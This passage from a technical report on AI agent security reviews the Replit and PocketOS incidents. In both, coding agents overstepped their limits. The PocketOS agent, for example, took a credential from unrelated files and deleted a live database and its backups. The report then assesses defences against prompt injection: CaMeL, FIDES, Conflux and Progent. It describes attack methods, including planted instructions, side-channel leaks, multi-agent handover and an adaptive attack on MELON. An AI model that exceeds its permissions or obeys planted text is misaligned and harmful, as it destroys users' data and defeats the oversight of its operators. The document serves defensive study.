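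Masad also responded to complaints about the freeze by promising a mode for planning without touching the code. Sawers (2025), in *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode*, reported that it had arrived by October. Replit's *Plan mode* describes a setting in which users could discuss a project without changing its code or data. SaaStr had already doubted that such a mode would enforce a freeze, since it helps only while the user stays in it. Replit has since moved away from a separate mode and now tells users to ask for planning in ordinary language, and to say explicitly when they want a plan without implementation. Separate databases make the live data much safer than in 2025, but users who want the agent to leave the code alone must again rely, as Lemkin did, on an instruction that the model may not follow.

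### If an attacker had asked for the deletion

If a contact record in Lemkin's app had contained a planted instruction to clear the tables and start again, the agent could have followed it under the 2025 design and deleted the same data with the same credential. The separate databases would prevent both this deletion and the one that happened, because the agent's credential can't write to the live database.

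An attacker who knew about the separation could try to use planted text to get the agent to write a routine into the app that deletes customer records once the app is published. The database would accept the deletions because the published app legitimately holds the live credential. The approval step might not catch the routine, since it looks for changes to the database's structure, and the routine would delete rows while the app was running. Somebody would have to review the code or notice the routine in testing. Such a routine could also end up in an app by accident, but an attacker can make it look harmless.

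The recovery features would reverse a sudden deletion, no matter who caused it. They are weaker against an attacker who has the app alter a few records a day, because the correct versions of the first records altered may drop out of the seven-day history before anyone notices. They also don't protect against disclosure. The agent can read live data through the replica, so an attacker could use injected text to try to make it send customers' details elsewhere, and restoring the database would not retrieve them.

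Plan mode, unlike better documentation, would have stopped the planted instruction if the mode withheld the tools that make changes. If it only added a prompt telling the model not to use them, the model might have followed the planted instruction instead.

### PocketOS: a similar deletion in 2026

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them.

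The agent had been doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. Botcrawl adds that the agent searched files unrelated to its task, found a Railway token there, and used it to delete the wrong volume.

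As in Lemkin's case, the agent afterwards wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken, and the confession is equally weak evidence of why it acted. Crane's criticisms of the permission design don't depend on it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* summarises them: Railway's tokens carried broad permissions across environments, its interface deleted a volume without asking for confirmation, and Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data.

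Written rules again forbade an action that a working credential allowed. PocketOS, unlike Lemkin, already had separate test and live systems, but the separation failed because the token worked in both. If the token had been limited to staging, the agent that went looking for it could not have used it on the live volume. Someone had also created the token and left it where the agent could read it, so an inventory of stored credentials might have revealed the danger before the agent found the token.

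Recovery was harder at PocketOS than at SaaStr. Lemkin's data probably survived because Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, kept earlier versions that it could restore, and the agent's command evidently didn't affect them. At PocketOS, one request deleted both the data and the backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of customer data, and TechSpot describes staff rebuilding records by hand. However, a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026) says the incident ended well and credits Railway's involvement, so the accounts of lasting loss may describe the situation before Railway stepped in.

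With a delay before permanent deletion, the outcome would have depended less on the host's help. When a user removes a live database from Replit, the company keeps it for seven days and can restore it on request. If Railway had applied the same rule to requests from programs as well as people, Crane would have had a week to reverse the deletion, which took the agent nine seconds.

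## CaMeL and Conflux: permissions that depend on who influenced an action

At Replit, a narrower credential would have prevented the deletion, because the agent's work didn't require write access to live data. Other tasks do require a dangerous permission. For example, an assistant that emails a contract to the firm's lawyer needs permissions that would also let it email the contract to a stranger. CaMeL, FIDES and Conflux are research designs that allow or refuse such an action based on its provenance, the record of who or what supplied the data behind it. All three check provenance outside the model, before the agent acts.

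### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the agent's work between two language models. The planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not the data the tools return. The quarantined model reads that data, including any instructions planted in an email, but has no tools to carry them out.

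*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, explains why this separation isn't enough. An attacker can no longer change which tools the agent calls, but can still change the values passed to them, such as a recipient's address. CaMeL therefore adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that serves as Anderson's reference monitor. The planner writes its plan as code in a restricted form of Python, and the interpreter runs the code and makes the tool calls. The interpreter also tags every value with its sources and permitted readers.

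Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that inspects the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. CaMeL calls the tags "capabilities", a term Hardy used for tokens that gave their holder a right. CaMeL's tags describe a piece of data, and the policy decides whether to allow the call.

### An email task, step by step

Suppose a user asks the office assistant to find the lawyer's address in the mailbox and send her the launch contract. An attacker has sent the user an email claiming that the lawyer has a new address, which in fact belongs to the attacker. From the request alone, the planner might write this program, which follows the pattern of a shorter one in *CaMeLoT*:

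```
messages = search_mail("lawyer address")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the lawyer's address", messages)
contract = read_file("launch_contract.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

The interpreter runs the search and stores the results as `messages`, with tags that record the senders as sources. The planner has already finished and doesn't see the results.

In the second line, the quarantined model reads the messages and has to return an email address. Because of the planted email, it returns the attacker's address. The interpreter stores this as `address` and tags it as coming from the messages.

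The third line loads the contract. The contract's tags list the user and the lawyer's real address as permitted readers, because the firm has shared the file with them.

Only the fourth line can do harm. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable policy, which forbids sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. The attacker's address isn't among the contract's permitted readers, so the interpreter refuses the call.

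If the planted email had instead told the assistant to forward every contract in the file store, nothing would have happened, because the program has no line that forwards them. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one.

The policy's protection depends on the list of readers. If a rival bidder is also allowed to read the contract, an attacker who plants the bidder's address gets the contract sent to the wrong person, and the check passes. If the lawyer has a new address, the policy blocks a legitimate email. Narisetty and colleagues note that when untrusted data must drive an important action, CaMeL asks the user. An attacker can then try to deceive the user, and a user who sees many such questions may stop reading them.

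CaMeL also does not protect the text that people read. If the user had asked for a summary of the mailbox, a planted line could still have made the summary misleading. Preventing this is outside CaMeL's stated aims.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most of the evidence on these designs comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has simulated environments for office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking, with 97 user tasks such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. Each environment also has attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address, which the benchmark plants in data the agent will read. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases.

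AgentDojo measures how many tasks an agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues score the results with ordinary code that checks the final state of the environment. They avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. When they published the benchmark, the best models completed fewer than 66 per cent of the tasks even without an attack.

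Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. Both figures are for OpenAI's o3 model. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

In a later test, CaMeL's policies reduced task completion by much more. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. Turning on the policies lowered completion from 67 per cent to 37.5 per cent with one model and from 71 per cent to 37.5 per cent with the other. The banking suite has only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points. Garby and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with their own agent. But a separate group, whose result they cite,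 found something similar on the Slack tasks, where CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21. The 77 per cent figure may therefore be a poor guide to how much strict policies reduce task completion in a given kind of work.

The reruns also show that much of the protection comes from fixing the plan in advance. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attacker needs a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would never contain. Across the two models, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without policies and in none of 588 with them. On these attacks, the policies prevented only a few successes and roughly halved the number of tasks completed. They could help more against an attacker who knows CaMeL's design and targets the arguments of planned calls, which AgentDojo's ready-made attacks don't do.

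Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, enforces a subset of CaMeL's policies and completes more tasks than CaMeL does. Its planner can mark certain untrusted values as acceptable when it writes the plan, before it reads anything an attacker could have written. This is called endorsement, and it is safest when the value comes from a short list. If an agent sorts incoming mail into eight categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply, an attacker can choose among eight subjects but can't write a new one. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks. Endorsement explains only part of its lead over CaMeL. With Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75 per cent of the tasks with endorsement and 62.5 per cent without it. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori with endorsement succeeded.

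Both successes came from a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and pay as it instructs, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. Because the user has asked the agent to obey the file, a provenance check must either block every payment that depends on it or let the attacker's payment through. One of the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original tests was of this kind, and the CaMeL paper places it outside its threat model. The other counted as a success only because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, as the user wanted, and AgentDojo's check found the attacker's text in the answer.

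### Where CaMeL loses track

The interpreter can protect data only if it tracks the data's influence. Private data can affect an action without being copied into the action's arguments. Suppose a program emails an outsider only if the user's bank balance exceeds a threshold. Even a blank email would reveal that the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL blocks simple leaks like this one because its interpreter detects that the decision to send depends on private data.

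Garby and colleagues found a way round this using an extra variable, `rich`. The program sets `rich` to true, then changes it to false if the balance is low. CaMeL updates a variable's tags only when a line that changes the variable runs. When the balance is high, the line doesn't run, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public tag. The program then sends the email if `rich` is true, and the policy check detects no private data.

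The CaMeL paper itself demonstrated two such side channels, as Narisetty and colleagues recount. One passes information through an indirect dependency, and the other through an error that the attacker triggers. The paper also discussed a timing leak, which CaMeL's implementation mitigates, and concluded that CaMeL remains vulnerable to side channels. CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that its interpreter does not track. Garby and colleagues argue that an attacker could exploit this loop to repeat a yes-or-no leak and extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

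Provenance can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. An orchestrator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent correctly treated this instruction as untrusted data. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats the orchestrator's messages as its user's requests. The notification agent's planner read the planted instruction and added a line to its program that emailed the data out.

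Peters-Gill and colleagues ran this test without any policies on tool calls, so it shows a failure of control-flow integrity. A policy on who may read the applicants' data could have stopped the email if the handover had preserved the data's tags. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels and keeps the tags attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between the two CaMeL results suggests that the benchmark contains few attacks that exploit the handover.

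### FIDES: labels on what the agent has read

CaMeL's planner commits to a program before it sees any results, which is awkward when the next step depends on them. If a user asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, the agent has to read the list to know which tools it needs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result.

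FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether it comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When data is combined, so are its labels. If Ava and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of both. FIDES also keeps a combined label for everything the model has read so far, so one email from a stranger makes the whole conversation untrusted. A policy can then block the agent from sending email outside the firm.

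To avoid losing its permissions this way, FIDES can store a tool's result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the contents to another tool without reading them. If the model needs to know something about the contents, a quarantined model answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo; without policy checks, some attacks succeeded. With policies enforced, it completed 8 per cent more tasks on average than a basic agent when using GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when using o1, a model trained to reason at length. With the checks off, the extra machinery lowered task completion by 6.3 per cent. FIDES doesn't track what a program's decisions reveal about secrets, so its confidentiality guarantee doesn't cover the bank-balance leak. Narisetty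 and colleagues add that the deployed version treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a forgotten label removes the protection.

### Conflux: everyone behind an action must have the right to take it

CaMeL and FIDES both need someone to write policies for tools or labels. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, take the permissions from the access-control system that an organisation already has. Their principals are users and other agents who can write something that the agent reads. Let P(u, a) mean that principal u currently has permission to take action a, and let I(a) be the set of principals whose information influenced a. An action escalates privileges if

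there is a u in I(a) for whom P(u, a) is false.

This definition of privilege escalation compares an action with the rights of the people who influenced it, whereas Ji and colleagues compare the action with what the user's request requires.

Nobody can observe influence directly, so Conflux keeps a record that should include everyone in I(a). The record, called the decision context and written here as D(a), contains the authors of everything the agent has read in the current run, along with the sources of the action's sensitive arguments. The central rule allows a only if P(u, a) is true for every u in D(a). If Perm(u) is the set of actions open to u, the agent may choose only from

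⋂ Perm(u), taken over every u in D(a).

Reading something by a new author can shrink this intersection but never enlarge it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt relate the rule to Biba's 1977 model, in which a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to a lower level of trust. Conflux records each author's identity instead of Biba's single trust level, so Ben can be trusted for one action but not another.

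In the paper's example of an attack, Ava asks the agent to create a calendar event, and it does so because she has permission. If the agent has also read a document by an outsider, the outsider joins the decision context, and the rule blocks the event because the outsider may not create one. The rule doesn't depend on detecting an injection. By the same reasoning, it would block the event even if the document were harmless, so an assistant that reads mail from strangers would lose most of its powers for the rest of the run.

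### The theorem and its assumptions

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that an agent under this rule never escalates privileges, provided that five assumptions hold:

- Every action the rule covers goes through the check. It proceeds only if the rule and Conflux's separate checks on reading, visibility, consent and arguments all allow it.
- The provenance record names everyone whose input influenced the model's proposal or the action, including input that only selected a tool or a recipient. If someone copies text into a new document, the record for the copy keeps the original authors.
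- The software applies the intersection rule as written.
- Just before the action, the system confirms that it is the same action it approved and that the permissions haven't changed.
- The system knows who is in the decision context, and the context contains at least one principal.

The proof traces the agent's run. Each read adds authors to the record and removes none, so when the agent acts, the record contains everyone who influenced the action. The rule allows the action only if each of them may take it, so the action doesn't escalate privileges under the definition.

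Accurate provenance is the hardest assumption to satisfy, as Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge. They describe an attacker who controls a gateway that carries messages to the agent. The attacker writes nothing, but lets one trusted colleague's message through and holds back another's that contradicts it. This influences what the agent does, but the provenance record lists only the colleague whose message arrived.

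A record that names too many people can make an agent refuse safe tasks. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of recording provenance on 351 small symbolic cases, without a language model. Checking only the person who made the request allowed every secure task but also all 48 vulnerable executions. Checking everyone who might have written the data stopped those executions but refused 35 of 208 tasks that the agent could have completed securely. Checking only authenticated contributors stopped all 48 and refused none of the 208. An organisation whose shared documents record who could edit them, but not who did, would be limited to the second method.

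The tests don't show how the design would perform in an office. In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's AgentDojo runs, the agents only read data, so the rule never had to stop them from changing anything. Their other results concern simplified models of the defence. The theorem doesn't cover messages, which Conflux's visibility and consent checks govern, and doesn't guarantee that a permitted action has a safe recipient or amount. CaMeL's list of readers therefore deals more directly with the danger in the case of the contract and the planted address.

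### Why the defence needs information from both sides

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt argue that training a better model would not remove the need for this record-keeping. They imagine two runs in which the user makes the same request and the model reads the same text. In the first run, the text comes from someone with permission to take the resulting action, and in the second it comes from an attacker without that permission. A deterministic defence that sees only the request and the text has to make the same decision in both runs, so it either allows an unauthorised action in the second or refuses a legitimate one in the first. The runs differ in who wrote the text, and that information is recorded outside the text.

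Strictly, this proves that such a defence can't block every unauthorised action while allowing every authorised one. They present it as a proof that the defence can't guarantee confinement, but a defence that refuses everything does guarantee confinement without knowing any authors, as they say later in the paper. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, makes the same point about his own formal test, which compares an agent with a reference agent that runs under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. If the monitor denies every call, neither agent can leak anything, so the agent being tested passes, and whether it completes any tasks has to be checked separately.

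Knowing the authors and their permissions isn't enough either. Suppose Ava may archive a record and update it. She asks for the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday. The principals and their permissions are the same on both days, so a rule based only on those can't determine which action she wants. Something has to interpret her request, and in an agent that is usually the model. So in Conflux the model proposes an action, and the rule determines whether it is admissible.

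### Ava and Ben

The main example in *Conflux* concerns a report. Ava asks the agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report that Ben wrote. Suppose the organisation has given them these permissions:

Perm(Ava) = {update record, delete record, close ticket}

Perm(Ben) = {update record, close ticket}

Once the agent has read the report, its decision context is {Ava, Ben}, so it may take only the actions that both Ava and Ben may take, which are updating the record and closing the ticket. The update goes ahead. If Ben has hidden an instruction in the report to delete the record, the rule blocks the deletion because he may not delete records himself. The rule would allow a hidden instruction to close the ticket, since Ben could have done that without the agent.

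Now suppose Ben is a contractor who writes reports but has no right to change customer records:

Perm(Ben) = {close ticket}

The intersection now allows only closing the ticket, so the rule blocks the update, even though Ava asked for it and has the right to make it, and the status Ben gave may be correct. She could read the report and change the record by hand, but the agent can't do it for her. CaMeL could allow the update if the tool's policy accepts a value from Ben, because the plan comes from Ava's request and he supplies only one value in it.

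The organisation could give Ben permission to update records, but then he could change them without Ava. Conflux's design includes a narrower option, in which Ava delegates one specified action to Ben, but the current version doesn't enable it. Ava could also type the status into a new request, but the record would then name only her as author, even though the content came from Ben. This would break the assumption that copies keep their original authors.

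Reordering the work helps with some tasks. If the agent has to close one ticket for Ava and then read an outsider's report, it can close the ticket first, while the decision context contains only her. It can also read the report in a separate branch that doesn't affect the main run. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this exposure planning. It doesn't help with the update to the customer's record, because that action needs Ben's status.

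### When only the user has influenced the agent

Suppose Ava asks the agent to tidy the customer records, meaning that it should merge duplicates, but it deletes all the inactive records. The agent has read nothing written by anyone else, so the decision context is {Ava}. Ava has permission to delete records, so the rule allows the deletions. They don't count as privilege escalation, because the only principal who influenced them had the right to make them. The theorem and its five assumptions can therefore all hold even when the agent deletes records that Ava wanted to keep.

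This is an inference from the definition, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt don't work through such a case. They do say that an adversary may use authority it already holds without escalating privileges, and the inference extends that reasoning to a user who isn't an adversary and an agent that has misunderstood her. In Conflux, a call to the model produces a proposal and adds nobody to the decision context, so the rule allows the deletions whatever led the model to propose them.

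CaMeL has a similar gap. If the planner misreads Ava's request and writes deletions into the program, the interpreter will carry them out unless the deletion tool's policy forbids it, because both the request and the planner are trusted. Costa and colleagues note in their threat model for FIDES that models misinterpret users and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted, and that the consequences can resemble those of an attack.

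CaMeL produces a complete program before taking any action, so the program can be checked before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension examines every path through the program and rejects the program if any path breaks a rule, such as one against cutting a computer off from the network without the incident-response team's approval. A similar rule could require approval before any deletion. The extension can also derive requirements from the user's request, but a language model helps interpret that request, and the model might repeat the planner's misunderstanding.

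Replit's agent was in much the same position as Ava's. Lemkin had the right to delete his own database, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone else's text influenced the agent. Conflux's rule would probably have allowed the deletion, because the freeze existed only in the conversation. If Lemkin had been able to record the freeze in the access-control system, even he would have had no permission to delete anything during it, and the rule would have blocked the deletion.

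An organisation can close part of this gap by withholding deletion from agents that act for Ava, or by using Conflux's separate consent check to require her consent each time. It has to add these restrictions itself. The organisation let Ava delete records because it trusted her to know when a record was no longer needed, but the access-control system gives her agent the same permission whether or not the agent can judge that.

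## Progent: rules checked at every tool call

An organisation can give an agent narrower permissions than the person it works for has, and can tailor them to a single task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. Progent sits between the agent and its tools and checks each tool call against a policy, a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. A person can write the policy, or a language model can write it from the user's request and revise it during the task.

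### Three payments under one policy

Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, such as an exact value, an upper limit or a text pattern. Progent allows a call if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does.

Suppose an office manager asks a payment agent to pay the October invoice from Northfield, the firm's usual cleaning company, and to spend no more than £500. In simplified notation, the policy might be:

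```
allow read_file  when path == "invoices/cleaning_october.pdf"
allow send_money when recipient == "NORTHFIELD-01" and amount <= 500
```

The agent reads the invoice for £180 and requests `send_money("NORTHFIELD-01", 180)`. The call meets both conditions of the second rule, so Progent allows it.

Now suppose an attacker has planted a line in the invoice that tells the agent to pay a processing fee to another account. The agent requests `send_money("STRANGER-77", 180)`. No rule allows that recipient, so Progent blocks the call. By default, it returns a message that gives the reason and repeats the user's task, so the agent can still make the real payment. A rule can instead stop the agent or have the user decide.

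In the third case nobody has tampered with the invoice, but the agent misreads £180 as £480 and requests `send_money("NORTHFIELD-01", 480)`. Progent allows the payment because the recipient is right and the amount is under the limit. It would block a mistaken payment to a stranger, as it did the injected one, but it can't detect a mistake that stays within the rules.

These rules also don't account for earlier payments, so the agent could pay £180 ten times and pass the check each time. Ji and colleagues make the related criticism that Progent and similar systems often consider only single exchanges between an agent and a tool, and overlook risks that arise over long conversations or between several agents.

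### How a policy changes during a task

The office manager named the recipient and the limit, but users often leave such details to a document the agent hasn't read yet. Shi and colleagues' main example is a to-do list in an email. As in the FIDES to-do list example, the agent learns which tools it needs only by reading the list, so a policy fixed at the start would block most of the task.

Progent therefore lets a language model propose a new policy after a tool call. The model first decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing the tool's result, since the result could contain an injection. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. Progent applies the new policy P′ automatically only if

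A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing that P blocked. To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If the draft lowers the payment limit from £500 to £200, the solver looks for a payment that is at most £200 but more than £500. There is none, so Progent applies the new limit. If the draft adds STRANGER-77 as a recipient, the solver finds a payment that only the new policy allows. Progent treats this as an expansion, which needs approval. Users can choose to review expansions themselves, approve or deny all of them automatically, or set a different rule for each tool.

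Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can shrink between approvals but can't grow. An injection that deceives the policy-writing model therefore can't add a permission unless a person or an automatic setting approves it.

Narrowing a policy only removes permissions, so Shi and colleagues treat it as safe, but an attacker may be able to influence which permissions remain. Suppose the manager had asked the agent only to pay the cleaning invoice, and the first policy allowed payment to any account. If an attacker has changed the account number on the invoice, the model may narrow the policy to allow payment only to the attacker's account. Progent would apply that change without human approval, because the old policy already allowed the payment.

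### Results on two benchmarks

On AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test CaMeL, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

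In the run that produced the 1.0 per cent figure, Progent automatically approved every policy expansion to simulate a careless user. The result therefore reflects how well the model wrote policies and how well Progent enforced them, not the effect of monotonic confinement. When Shi and colleagues kept the first policy throughout, 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeded.

When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so reviewers had few to consider. But Shi and colleagues assumed that reviewers were security-conscious and would refuse to add a malicious address, so the result shows what careful review can achieve and may not hold for ordinary users.

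Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The model that wrote the policy had allowed the wrong tool, and Progent enforced the policy as written. When people who knew which tools to trust wrote the rules by hand, no attacks succeeded.

Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs, and it doesn't protect the text an agent writes to its user. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, reports somewhat higher attack success rates for Progent with GPT-4o, of 2.2 per cent on AgentDojo and 8.0 per cent on Agent Security Bench.

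### Why fixed test sets mislead

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks measures resistance to those attacks, but real attackers can change theirs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Most of the defences had shown attack success near zero in their original evaluations. The automated attackers repeatedly proposed a text, measured how well it worked and revised it, with a large computing budget. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences.

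One of the defences, Spotlighting, puts markers around tool results so that the model can tell them apart from the user's instructions. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against it as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with the standard attacks to 96 per cent with the adaptive one.

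The attack on MELON shows how attackers can use knowledge of a defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the tool results, and flags a possible injection if the same tool calls appear in both runs. Attackers who knew this added a line telling the model to ignore the malicious instructions if it was summarising a file. The malicious call then appeared only in the first run, and 95 per cent of attacks succeeded.

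Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove it robust, a point Anderson had made about attempts to break into operating systems. They advise developers to try to break their own defences and to make it easy for others to try.

The twelve defences rely on prompts, training, filters or hidden tests, and all of them need a model to recognise or resist hostile text. Progent's check doesn't, so an attacker can't get STRANGER-77 accepted as NORTHFIELD-01 through better wording. However, the model that updates the policy does read text an attacker may have written, so it could have the same weakness as the models in the twelve defences. An attacker can also look for a harmful action that the current rules allow.

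Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on the update model, again with every expansion approved. One injection gave the model instructions to follow if it was updating a policy, and another reminded it to permit the tools the attack needed. The third used AgentVigil, an automated tool that searches for effective injections. The attacks raised the success rate only slightly.

### The LaunchSafe test

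In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe independently repeated this kind of test. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, paired each task with every attacker goal in its suite, and ran the experiment three times. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

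| Suite | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack was a handwritten text meant to make the policy-writing model permit the malicious action by presenting it as a necessary step that somebody had already authorised. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that it did worse than the standard attack because the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. If so, the 2.6 per cent is partly due to a weak attack.

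The workspace suite can't show whether Progent works, because no attack succeeded there even without a defence. In the example examined, the agent read the injection and simply answered the user's question. For banking and Slack alone, the average attack success rate is about 39 per cent without a defence, 6 per cent with Progent and 4 per cent with Progent under the adaptive attack, so Progent still reduces the success of standard attacks about sixfold.

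Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attack, from 45.2 per cent to 27.1 per cent. Nearly all of the loss was in Slack and workspace tasks, while completion of banking tasks stayed at 31.9 per cent. Each task needed about 15 times as many language model calls, because Progent uses a model to write the policy and consider updates to it.

Narisetty and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. They tested one small model with one adaptive text. They didn't run an attack that optimises its wording using the model's internal calculations, or one that works entirely through calls the policy already allows. LaunchSafe builds its own security tools on this kind of enforcement, so it has a commercial interest in the approach.

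### When the task is less predictable

Two other tests used harder tasks instead of cleverer attacks, and both found much greater downsides. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 shopping, software and everyday tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. Some of the third-party instructions it reads are helpful, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent has more tools to choose from.

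With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDyn from 37.8 per cent to 1.7 per cent. But it also reduced the share of tasks completed without any attack from 53.3 per cent to 6.7 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that stayed most useful under Progent, task completion fell from 51.7 per cent to 25.0 per cent. Li and colleagues found that the policy writer struggled to assign accurate permissions when there were many tools. The errors accumulated until Progent blocked almost everything useful, which accounts for part of the low attack success.

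Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan in this way, which may explain why Shi and colleagues saw so little loss of useful work and so few expansions. An organisation with more open-ended work can expect more approval requests or more failed tasks. Three of the AgentDyn researchers also developed DRIFT, which completed 30 per cent of tasks on their benchmark with GPT-4o, more than Progent did. They therefore had an interest in the comparison, but a separate group also found a large loss of useful work.

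In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Progent on AgentDyn with policy updates turned off. With GPT-4o-mini, successful attacks fell from 282 to 66 out of 560, and completed tasks fell from 27 to 3 out of 60. With a Qwen3.5 model, however, successful attacks rose from 180 to 510. A check that only blocks calls shouldn't increase successful attacks, so a fault in the setup or scoring is more likely than a weakness in Progent. Shi and colleagues had already found an AgentDojo task whose scoring counted a malicious call as successful even when Progent had blocked it.

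### Who writes the policy, and from what information

AgentDyn's failed tasks came from rules that were too strict, while a rule that is too loose can let an attack through. The check enforces either kind of rule exactly, so the result depends on who wrote the policy and what they knew.

An organisation, a developer or a user can write general rules by hand that apply to every task, and Progent's language model writes the rules for a particular task. Progent consults the general rules first. A finance department could therefore set a limit that no task can lift:

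```
forbid send_money when amount > 1000
```

The rule would work differently if the department instead wrote `allow send_money when amount <= 1000`, though the two versions look like the same limit on a quick read. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, Progent checks the task's policy only if no general rule matches the call. A payment of £180 to STRANGER-77 would match the general rule and go through, even though the task's policy allows payments only to Northfield. A payment of £1,500 wouldn't match the general rule, so the task's policy would decide it, and the £1,000 limit would have no effect.

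The language model that writes a task's first policy receives only the user's request and the list of tools. Progent assumes the request is trustworthy, but the request may be incomplete. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file without giving the recipient or amount. As with the file-based payments that caused problems for CaMeL and Randori, the policy must either allow payment to anyone or rely on a bill that an attacker may have altered.

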